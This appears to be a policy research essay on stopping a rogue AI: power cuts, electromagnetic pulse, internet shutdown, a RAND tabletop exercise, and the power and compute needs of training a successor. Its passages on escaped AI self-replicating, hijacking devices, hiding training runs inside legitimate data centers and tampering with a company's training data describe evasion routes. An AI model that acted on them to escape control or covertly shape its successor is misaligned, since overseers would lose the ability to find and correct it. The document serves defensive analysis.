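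The Texas threshold of 75 megawatts is about 3,700 times the maximum draw of the two nodes at the treaty's limit, and enough to supply nearly 59,000 H100s, before counting any cooling. A building with a thousand nodes would draw 10 megawatts, far below the threshold. A utility can still disconnect smaller customers in the ordinary way, but somebody has to tell it which ones. If nobody can, the utility can be sure of cutting off a hidden node only by cutting off everyone around it as well.

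## Regional blackouts, electromagnetic pulse and internet shutdown

If authorities can't tell which building a rogue AI is running in, they could try to cut off infrastructure for everyone in the area by blacking out the region, damaging its electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or shutting down the internet. Barnett and colleagues list the first two among last resorts that need more research.

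In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on AI that might prompt such measures. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could already do many of the tasks involved in self-replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic thought such models might hijack cheap internet-connected devices for computing power, which would leave no central point to shut off. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought this was somewhat exaggerated and said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis.

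In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered a much more dangerous AI, one that had spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked only at technical measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. This excluded cutting power to data centers, which is too local, though he thinks local measures are probably a critical part of any overall strategy.

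The three remaining options were electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. Vermeer thinks the programs are more likely to work than the other two, but they are highly speculative. A program free enough to defeat a rogue AI might also be hard to control.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse. The part that matters most for electronics is a very short, intense burst that creates a voltage along any conductor. At its strongest, it reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, or 500 volts across a one-centimeter wire, which can permanently damage small components. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable. A slower part of the pulse can damage the power grid.

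Buildings weaken the pulse before it reaches the equipment inside. According to Vermeer, a building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field about tenfold, so the same centimeter of wire would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Masonry and concrete weaken it less, but still significantly. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against the pulse. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much equipment would fail unless an actual pulse is set off.

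A larger bomb wouldn't help much, because the field stops growing above a certain explosive yield. To get the strongest field on the ground, the explosion has to be less than about 100 kilometers up. The pulse then reaches more than a million square kilometers, but only about 100,000 of them, directly below, receive more than three-quarters of the maximum. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers:

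8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80 detonations

Vermeer's own estimate is 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one ionizes the atmosphere, which needs an unknown amount of time to recover before the next can produce a full pulse.

Such an attack would look to other countries like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer warns that nuclear-armed adversaries, and even partners, might respond in kind unless the United States had convincingly explained its intentions. The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If the AI could restore itself from backups, people would have destroyed computers and power supplies they needed to keep fighting it.

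Vermeer doesn't consider small installations separately, but one can infer from his figures what a pulse might do to one. The power and network cables of a node in an ordinary building would pick up some of the pulse, while the walls and any surge protection would reduce it. The node's survival would depend largely on luck. Vermeer thinks a pulse might disrupt the grid effectively, so its main effect on hidden nodes would probably be a blackout that nobody could quickly reverse.

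### Shutting down the internet

The internet consists of many separately owned networks that pass traffic to one another. Several paths usually connect any two of them, so when one path fails, traffic takes another. Vermeer found this redundancy a serious obstacle to each of the three methods he examined.

One way to shut down the internet is to disrupt routing. Networks constantly announce which addresses they can reach to neighboring networks. If all the largest operators withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would probably become unreachable. But most of those operators are likely to be outside the United States, monitoring systems might automatically restore the announcements, and a very capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

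Another targets the domain name system, which translates names such as rand.org into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more practical approach. However, many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Software that already has the numerical addresses doesn't need the names.

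The last method is to physically disconnect the internet. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Some traffic could still travel over satellites, smaller exchanges and the private links that large companies have built.

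A partial shutdown would slow the spread of large models much more than that of small ones. The files of Kimi K3 take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection and would take two weeks at a hundredth of that speed. A model with 30 billion weights, stored in 4 bits each, takes up about 15 gigabytes and would need less than three and a half hours even on the slower connection, and messages between copies are smaller still.

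Vermeer points out that all three methods would only contain a rogue AI, and that people would have to remove it by other means. A node that holds a whole model can keep running it without a connection. But the AI couldn't break into distant computers, pay for new ones or copy itself to them until the connection came back, so an internet shutdown would prevent much of the harm it might do.

An internet shutdown could work better against Anthropic's botnet, an AI spread across cheap devices, than against a single well-equipped node. A fifteen-gigabyte model probably wouldn't fit in a cheap TV's memory, so several devices would have to split one copy and exchange data for every token. If those devices were in different homes, losing the internet would stop the model from running.

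Shutting down the internet would do enormous damage. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how one cybersecurity company's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices in 2024. The internet kept working throughout, so engineers could use it to share the fix. In a deliberate shutdown, the people trying to remove the AI would have to coordinate without the internet.

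### Blacking out a region

Vermeer mentions cutting power to a region as a less destructive alternative to an electromagnetic pulse, but doesn't analyze the option. The argument below is an inference from the power figures for small installations, and nobody has tested it.

A blackout is a very imprecise way to stop a small machine. San Diego uses 800 megawatts on average, about 57,000 times the maximum draw of one B300 node. Even 100 such nodes would use less than 0.2% of the city's electricity. If investigators could narrow the search to a neighborhood of 1,000 homes, the blackout would cut off only about 86 times as much power as one node uses. Partial information about the AI's location could therefore make a blackout far less damaging.

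The blackout would stop only machines without another source of power. A home generator can supply ten kilowatts, and large data centers have backup power too. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. A regional blackout would shut down hijacked home devices almost immediately, but an AI renting machines in a commercial data center might keep running until the fuel ran out.

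The people looking for the AI would be working in the same blackout. They would need telephones, computers and fuel, and would be competing with hospitals and water systems for generators. The darkness might help them a little, since a building that still had power would be easier to notice, but many homes and businesses would also be running generators.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a rough idea of what a blackout would cost the economy. In its scenario, AI systems seize control of energy networks, and 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, a shortfall of 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours. If each missing megawatt-hour costs the economy $10,000 (an assumed round figure, since estimates vary widely), the total is $0.8 trillion to $2.5 trillion. On the same assumption, blacking out the whole United States would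 cost about $106 billion a day, not counting deaths.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by severity and puts widespread power shutdown in the most severe. Gruetzemacher expects such a shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He proposes using a measure only when the damage from the AI is roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. Under that rule, a few nodes committing fraud or attacking poorly defended companies wouldn't justify a regional blackout. An AI about to cause a catastrophe might, but Gruetzemacher thinks authorities would need to be extremely confident that a catastrophe was coming, and they might not be able to reach that confidence quickly.

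Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could lawfully cut an AI's power fast enough, even at a known data center. They list disconnection from the grid as the last of six steps, after measures such as revoking the AI's credentials and asking the data center's operator to shut it down. They expect that officials might disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. Even then, the data center would still have its backup generators, and any copies of the AI abroad would be unaffected.

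Preparation could reduce the harm. Gruetzemacher suggests making supplies of food and medicine more secure and giving power systems physical shutdown controls that a cyberattack can't bypass. He thinks leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the public could get through it, which might also deter an AI considering a takeover.

### When the power returns

The weights would still be on disk after a blackout, so a node could be running again within minutes of the power's return. Unless someone found the machine during the outage, a three-day blackout would delay the AI by little more than three days.

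For this reason Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes it. He warns that lifting containment before the AI is gone "essentially resets the clock", because dormant copies could start running again. Authorities could restore electricity but leave networks off, or replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher considers replacement the safest course but doubts that anyone would choose it unless the damage was already close to existential.

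A utility could also restore power one district at a time, after inspectors had checked each one. But a node that draws as much power as a few air conditioners wouldn't stand out in a district's total load, so the inspectors would have to search building by building, which the blackout was supposed to make unnecessary.

A blackout could still be worthwhile if people used the delay well. Engineers outside the region might fix the software flaw that the AI used to spread, or cancel the passwords and accounts it had stolen. A blackout would work best soon after an escape, while all the copies were still in one region.

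### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also studied how American officials might choose among such measures. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer (2025), describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with different groups, beginning in spring 2025. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and participants played senior members of the National Security Council who had to advise the president on how to respond.

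The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants didn't know who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

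The groups had 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official among 12 participants, while another had only officials.

The participants' choices in the first turn depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Mobilizing against China while seeking its close cooperation would be very difficult, so a wrong guess could rule out the response needed.

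Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable equipment, but they doubted that the government could do this on a large scale and didn't know which systems to unplug first. They asked for estimates of the social and economic side effects.

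Once they knew the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Participants in one run added that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the government would need a separate, secure way to communicate. All the groups wanted backup systems for critical services and a channel to China set up before any crisis.

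Smith and colleagues present the exercise as a way to explore a problem whose important factors are still uncertain. The exercise is reasonable evidence about what officials would want to know and where they might feel unprepared. The importance of attribution seems the most solid finding, because it came up in all four groups despite their different makeup. This finding also fits the Hugging Face intrusion, which took OpenAI four days to trace.

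But a discussion can't establish whether an electromagnetic pulse would destroy a server or whether a blackout would stop an AI, and four runs of one invented scenario can't show how likely such a crisis is. RAND decided in advance how far the agents had spread, which partly explains why participants were so pessimistic. They might have been more hopeful about an AI confined to a few nodes. All of them were advising the American president, so the exercise also couldn't test how China or Russia would react to a nuclear detonation overhead. RAND was considering giving participants in future runs a way to identify the attacker quickly, to see how that would change their decisions.

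## Why training a frontier successor needs a large power supply

A frontier training run draws as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes, usually at one site, so authorities could stop it by cutting power to that site alone, without blacking out the region. But a brief outage only delays the training, and somebody has to know that the site is being used for training that should be stopped.

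### How much power training uses now

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, estimates that the largest runs of that year drew 100 to 150 megawatts each. Grok 4 trained in Memphis at Colossus, which had a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts when it held 100,000 H100s. Colossus accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand. Two years earlier, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts.

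The leading models of 2026 probably took more computation, but their developers haven't published figures, so the two estimates here are outsiders' guesses. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a frontier model of 2026, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably that size. A comment on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, gives the same figure for 300 megawatts of chips running for three months.

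Data centers have grown even faster than the known training runs. By the end of November 2026, Colossus 2, also in Memphis, had overtaken New Carlisle as the largest AI data center. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts and matches the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. If all of it worked on one job at 40% of its theoretical speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now covers together have a capacity of 20,400 megawatts including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. On average, such sites draw 60–80% of their capacity.

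EPRI and Epoch AI made a forecast in August 2025. They expected the power of the largest training runs to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The reasoning starts from training computation, which had been growing about fourfold a year. Power grows more slowly than that because runs have been getting 26% longer each year, which spreads the work out, and chips have been getting 40% more efficient:

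4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.3

The higher growth rates come mostly from assuming that training runs will lengthen more slowly, which would force companies to build bigger clusters instead. Epoch AI cautions that the forecast doesn't model in detail whether anyone can supply that much electricity, and that the upper end may not be feasible.

Construction has roughly followed the lower end so far. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which means it grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.263 gigawatts in 2028, when EPRI expects individual training runs to draw 1 to 2 gigawatts. However, a site may not use all its capacity for one run.

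### Repeating Grok 4's training on a small supply

In training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% of their theoretical speed is a reasonable assumption. With the H100's 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, one node of eight does:

8 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second

5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^11 seconds, or about 5,000 years

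Epoch AI separately estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, or about 3,500 years on one node. The computation and chip-hour estimates would agree if the chips had reached 57% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, which would be high. Epoch AI says both estimates are significantly uncertain because xAI's public statements were often vague. But even if they are ten times too high, one node would still need centuries to do the training.

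Finishing the training run in 100 days would take about 18,000 nodes, or 146,000 H100s. The node at Brookhaven peaked at 8.4 kilowatts while training a language model, and NVIDIA's stated maximum is 10.2 kilowatts. At those rates, the computers would need 150 to 190 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses would add another 20–40%.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller supplies, using NVIDIA's maximum and leaving out cooling.

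| Power | H100 nodes | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Training done in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kilowatts | 10 | 500 years | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1 megawatt | 98 | 50 years | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 megawatts | 980 | 5 years | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 187 megawatts | 18,300 | 100 days | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

By EPRI's figures, GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the 10-megawatt site could do that much training on H100s in about 75 days. But GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, and a rogue AI in 2026 would be trying to improve on a much better one. The same amount of computation does, however, produce a better model now than it did then.

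Newer chips also shorten these times. EPRI estimates that the B200 performs 62% more operations per watt than the H100. Training at 8-bit precision could in theory double that efficiency, though EPRI doubts that developers would get the full benefit. With both gains, repeating Grok 4's training would take about 19 months at 10 megawatts or 16 years at 1 megawatt. If a successor needed Nesov's 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP instead, those times would rise to about 4 years and 41 years.

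The final training run is also only part of the work. Ostrovsky reports that at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. Most of the rest went to experiments, including dead ends. A rogue AI could skip some of these experiments by copying others' methods, but it would probably need to run some of its own to improve on them.

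Training for years isn't a very good strategy either, even for a patient AI. Suppose it starts a five-year run on 10 megawatts while chips become 40% more efficient every year. If it could get new chips, it would finish about six months sooner by waiting 18 months and starting on those instead. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to estimate how long a training run can usefully last. According to EPRI, many frontier runs already exceed 100 days, and developers have reasons not to let them get much longer.

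### Why a large training site is exposed

A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs its own high-voltage connection, which a utility has to plan, approve and build. In November 2026 Elon Musk said that a 500-kilovolt link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, would give Colossus 2 almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA hasn't stated a size or a date, and that its last documented approval was for somewhat over 100 megawatts. Whatever the link's final size, TVA will know where the electricity goes and be able to disconnect it.

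Cutting grid power is becoming less decisive as companies generate their own. Grid connections have been a bottleneck, so many sites use gas turbines instead. Colossus seems to have relied mostly on mobile gas turbines while Grok 4 was training. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a $3.4 billion deal in which Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators. Disconnecting a site that generates its own power from the grid might not interrupt its training.

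But a gas plant that size needs a continuous supply of fuel, normally through a pipeline that somebody can shut off, and it can't store enough gas on site to run for long. It is also hard to hide. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near Colossus after xAI installed its turbines.

Outdoor cooling equipment also reveals the site. When Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site has, it can estimate the power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, sometimes using thermal images as well. It expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is precise enough to distinguish a frontier training site from an ordinary warehouse, though it doesn't show what the computers are doing.

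Construction also takes a long time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for a site to reach one gigawatt after construction starts. Smaller sites can be much quicker. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days, so authorities might have only four months to notice a site that could train something like Grok 4. The builder would also have to buy the chips. EPRI cites an estimate of $7 billion for the Memphis cluster, about a thousand times the millions of dollars that Ngo thought would attract the authorities' attention.

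Finally, because the chips have to work in step, losing power to one part of the cluster stops the rest until operators remove the unpowered machines from the job. The chips also tend to be close together because of the network that connects them, though EPRI reports that developers have synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart and may manage longer distances. Spreading the work over more sites would make a single power cut less effective, but a run on Grok 4's scale would still use the same total amount of electricity.

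### What an outage does to a training run

Large training runs have to survive interruptions, because with 100,000 chips something breaks all the time. This is why the software regularly saves checkpoints, which contain the weights and the other numbers it needs to continue adjusting them. When the power comes back, the machines load the last checkpoint and carry on from there. The delay is:

delay = length of the outage + work lost since the last checkpoint + time to restart

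Suppose a 100-day run saves a checkpoint every hour and takes two hours to restart. A three-day blackout would delay it by three days and at most three more hours, so it would finish on day 104 instead of day 100. A one-hour cut every day would set it back about three and a half hours each time, including an average of half an hour of lost work. The run would then take about 117 days, so even daily cuts would delay it rather than prevent it.

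The model can be kept from being finished only by sustained measures, such as keeping the site off indefinitely, removing the chips, or holding the power supply so low that the run takes decades. Limiting a site to a tenth of its power isn't enough, since a 100-day run would still finish in under three years. Physical damage can lengthen an outage a lot if the operator has to replace large transformers or cooling equipment. Stopping the cooling usually wouldn't cause lasting damage, because the chips shut themselves down before the heat destroys them.

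The timing of the cut also matters, because a checkpoint is a working model, although it may need some further training before it is useful. A checkpoint from the first week of a run would be far behind existing models. One from the last week would probably be nearly as capable as the finished model, and anyone who had copied it could run it on far less hardware than was training it. So cutting the power late in a run might not prevent the successor.

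If the AI had copied a checkpoint elsewhere, it could in principle resume training on other hardware, but it would need a site of similar size to continue at the same speed. A training run is therefore much easier to keep stopped than a finished model, which needs only one surviving node to keep running.

### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of international security on how easy it is to disrupt these sites. They argue that if one country tries to monopolize extremely powerful AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

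They argue that a rival that did nothing would risk its survival whether or not the leading country kept control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it might let the leading country dominate everyone else. The rival therefore has a strong reason to act before the project is complete, and a government that knows this has less reason to start the project.

They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

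- spying on developers' communications, devices and facilities
- secretly degrading training runs or making chips fail more often
- openly launching cyberattacks on data centers, including their cooling, or on nearby power plants
- physically attacking data centers or the power plants that supply them
- attacking many data centers at once, or threatening things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and that a government couldn't easily protect itself. Burying a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and make cooling very difficult. Insiders and hackers could still damage it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

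The paper doesn't discuss checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from which training can resume. Because of them, an attack on a power plant or cooling system may delay a project by only a few days, so an attacker would have to cause lasting damage or strike repeatedly to stop it. Secretly degrading the training could do more harm, because each new checkpoint would include the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even without sabotage, so developers might not notice it. Even temporary damage may still deter a government that expects its rivals to keep attacking until it gives up.

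The theory also depends on rivals interpreting each other's actions correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack sites that only run consumer services. They also mention joint off-switches. These are proposals, and the evidence for MAIM is mostly an analogy with the Cold War. Nobody has seen how a government would respond if a rival cut the power to its largest data center.

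With a rogue AI, the threat might persuade a government to stop a reckless project before it got out of control, or to switch off a site that an escaped AI was using. It probably wouldn't deter the AI directly. An AI that wanted a successor would have to weigh the chance of losing a training site, but it has no cities or population to protect. The main point from the theory that still applies is that a site training a frontier model is physically hard to defend against a determined government.

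### Training inside a legitimate site

The main limit of cutting power is that somebody has to decide to do it. A rogue AI could train inside a legitimate data center without the operators' knowledge, so it wouldn't have to build anything. The data center would already have a grid connection, a cooling plant and valid permits, and its operators would work hard to keep the power on.

Whether an AI could plausibly hide an unauthorized training run inside an AI company depends on how much computing the run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing that year for research and training. A run on GPT-4's scale, spread over 100 days, would take about 5,900 H100s, or 0.3% of OpenAI's total. In a company that runs many experiments at once, an unauthorized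 run of that size could conceivably go unnoticed for a while.

A run on Grok 4's scale would be much harder to miss. It would take around 146,000 H100s for 100 days, which is more than 8% of what OpenAI had. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost $490 million, and someone would presumably question an expense that large. However, as companies expand, a run of this size takes up a smaller share of their compute. It would use about a tenth of Colossus 2.

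Large sites also have several users. SpaceXAI now rents some of its capacity to competitors, and Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The site's owner may therefore know little about what its customers are training. If the authorities suspected one user and cut power to the whole site, they would also stop the other two.

A rogue AI might not need to train a successor in secret. The leading companies are already trying to train more capable models, and an AI that helped with that work could tamper with the training data or code to influence the next model. The company would supply the chips, money and electricity, believing that it was training its own model, and the site's power use would not look unusual.

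The power meters that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated wouldn't help much here, because this site would be training openly. Investigators would need to know who started each job, what data it used and whether anyone had changed it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might eventually examine code and commands inside data centers without revealing companies' secrets, though they call the idea speculative. Until such inspectors exist, the developer's own staff are best placed to notice anything wrong.

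## Whether a system on small hardware can improve itself

A rogue AI without access to a large training site could still try to improve itself on whatever hardware it has. It already has a finished model, so it wouldn't have to start from scratch. It could write better tools for that model, adjust its weights, train a smaller model to imitate it, or look for training methods that need less computation. One node could do some of this in minutes, but other parts would take months or years.

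### Better tools and prompts

Changing the software around a model requires no training. The model writes a new program or new instructions for itself, tests them, and keeps them if they help. The main resource this uses is tokens. A typical coding session in AgentX uses roughly 6 million tokens, including text the model rereads. Kimi K3 on one B300 node processes that many every two minutes.

Better tools can help the same model do more. Prime Intellect, a company that builds AI training software, tested K3 on a research problem with each of two sets of tools. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that K3's best run with one set closed 52% of the gap to the human record, and its best run with the other closed 46%. Results on this problem vary a lot from run to run, so the difference could be chance.

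New software can also get more work out of the same hardware. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 frontier intelligence efficiency* describes how the GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote the code that does its arithmetic, which helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%. A similar saving on a node would mean about 25% more tokens, enough to run eleven K3 agents instead of nine. These gains don't make the model smarter, and they eventually run out because the chips have a maximum speed.

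### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning can take very little computing. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. But the solutions came from a Google Gemini model that was better at such problems. A rogue AI that is already more capable than the models it can consult would have no better model to supply such solutions.

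Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to turn an existing model into R1, and reported the computing time in *Nature* in 2025. The main experiment took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and raised the score on the same competition from 16% to 78%. All the work on R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what DeepSeek had used to train the original model.

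A smaller example, from 2026, comes from OpenRSI, a project that tests whether AI agents can improve on human training recipes. In one of its tasks, an agent applies reinforcement learning to a Qwen model with 122 billion weights, and each run takes 20,864 H100-hours.

In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Training it took 3% of the computation needed to train the original. Its developers used eight older Nvidia accelerators (V100s) for about 90 hours.

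Those were tiny models by today's standards. For a larger case, DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with about 800,000 examples. If each example were 7,000 tokens long (an assumption), they would total 5.6 billion tokens, which a B200 node running DeepSeek V4 Pro could write in about 34 days. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so for a student with 32 billion weights:

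6 × 32 billion × 5.6 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP

An H100 node could do that in about four days, and the whole project would take under six weeks. The student would normally be somewhat less capable than its teacher, so distillation would help a rogue AI run more copies on the same electricity, or move to smaller machines, rather than produce a more capable successor.

The table converts these costs into time on one node of eight accelerators, by dividing the accelerator-hours by eight.

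| Training | Accelerator-hours | Time on one node |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning s1 | 7 (H100) | 52 minutes |
| Distilling DistilBERT | 720 (V100) | 4 days |
| Reinforcement learning, 122 billion weights | 20,864 (H100) | 109 days |
| Main reinforcement-learning experiment for R1 | 101,000 (H800) | 17 months |
| All the work on R1 | 147,000 (H800) | 2.1 years |
| Grok 4 from scratch | 246 million (H100) | 3,500 years |

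Ten nodes, drawing about 100 kilowatts, could do all the work on R1 in eleven weeks, so cutting off large power supplies wouldn't reliably prevent reinforcement learning on the scale of early 2025. But training on that scale might not help a rogue AI much. R1 started from a model that had had little reinforcement learning, whereas the leading models of 2026 have already had a great deal, so the same effort would probably improve them less.

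The times in the table are also optimistic for large models, because training a model needs much more memory than running it. The software must store a correction for each weight and a record of past corrections, which commonly brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. For K3's 2.8 trillion weights, that is 45 terabytes, which would require 20 B300 nodes drawing up to 280 kilowatts. Developers can avoid most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a few extra ones, but this limits how much the model can change. A single node would also have little capacity left to run the AI during training.

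AI systems can already do some of this work themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. However, Sol had access to OpenAI's hardware and was training a model smaller than itself.

### How quickly the training barrier falls

None of these routes involves training a new frontier model, which is far beyond one node today. If its chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed, an H100 node performs about 10^23 FLOP in a year:

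3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 10^23 FLOP

By this measure, Grok 4's training took about 5,000 times as much. The 3,500 years in the table above come from Epoch AI's separate estimate of accelerator-hours. But better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the factor stays constant, the time until one node-year is enough to match Grok 4 is:

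years = log(5,000) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The lower estimate comes from a 2024 study of how much computation the main stage of training needed between 2012 and 2023. The higher one comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them, then measured how quickly the requirement fell. The weighted average was about 60× per year and the median was 16×. Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2× and 200×.

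| Yearly factor | Source | Years until one node-year matches Grok 4's training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Low end of Barnett's range | 7.8 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.7 |
| 20 | Scher's overall guess | 2.8 |
| 60 | High end of Barnett's range | 2.1 |

The node could start its one-year training run in 2033 at the slowest of these rates, or in the summer of 2027 at the fastest, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025. The rates are very uncertain. In Scher's data, the factor ranged from about 2 at one capability level to about 30,000 at another. A commenter argued that the result depended mainly on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed them, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

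Even at the fastest rate, the node would only produce another Grok 4. A rogue AI running Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost certainly more capable than that already, so it would have spent a year training a model weaker than itself. The leading companies would be using the same improvements in much larger data centers. If their training computation kept growing fourfold a year, a frontier run two years after Grok 4's would take about 80,000 node-years. Better algorithms let small hardware reach an old level of capability, but they don't help a small site catch up with a large one that also has them.

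The calculation matters more if governments stop large training runs. The most capable models would then stay roughly as capable as they were, and a system trained on a small hidden cluster might eventually match and then surpass them. This is why Barnett wants to restrict research into more efficient training as well as the training itself.

If chips became 40% more efficient each year and the AI could get new ones, the wait would fall from 7.8 years to about 5.9. Connecting a hundred nodes, which would draw a megawatt, would also shorten the wait by reducing the gap from a factor of 5,000 to a factor of 50. Closing that smaller gap would take about 3.6 years at the slowest rate and 1 year at the fastest.

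Other things would lengthen it. Scher measured how quickly others catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, and part of that speed comes from distillation, in which developers train smaller models on a large model's output. The computation that went into the large model doesn't count toward the smaller one's total, so the smaller model looks more efficient than it would if nobody had trained the large one. Epoch AI thinks better data, including data written by other models, accounts for most of the progress. If large training runs stopped, model-written data would probably stop improving too.

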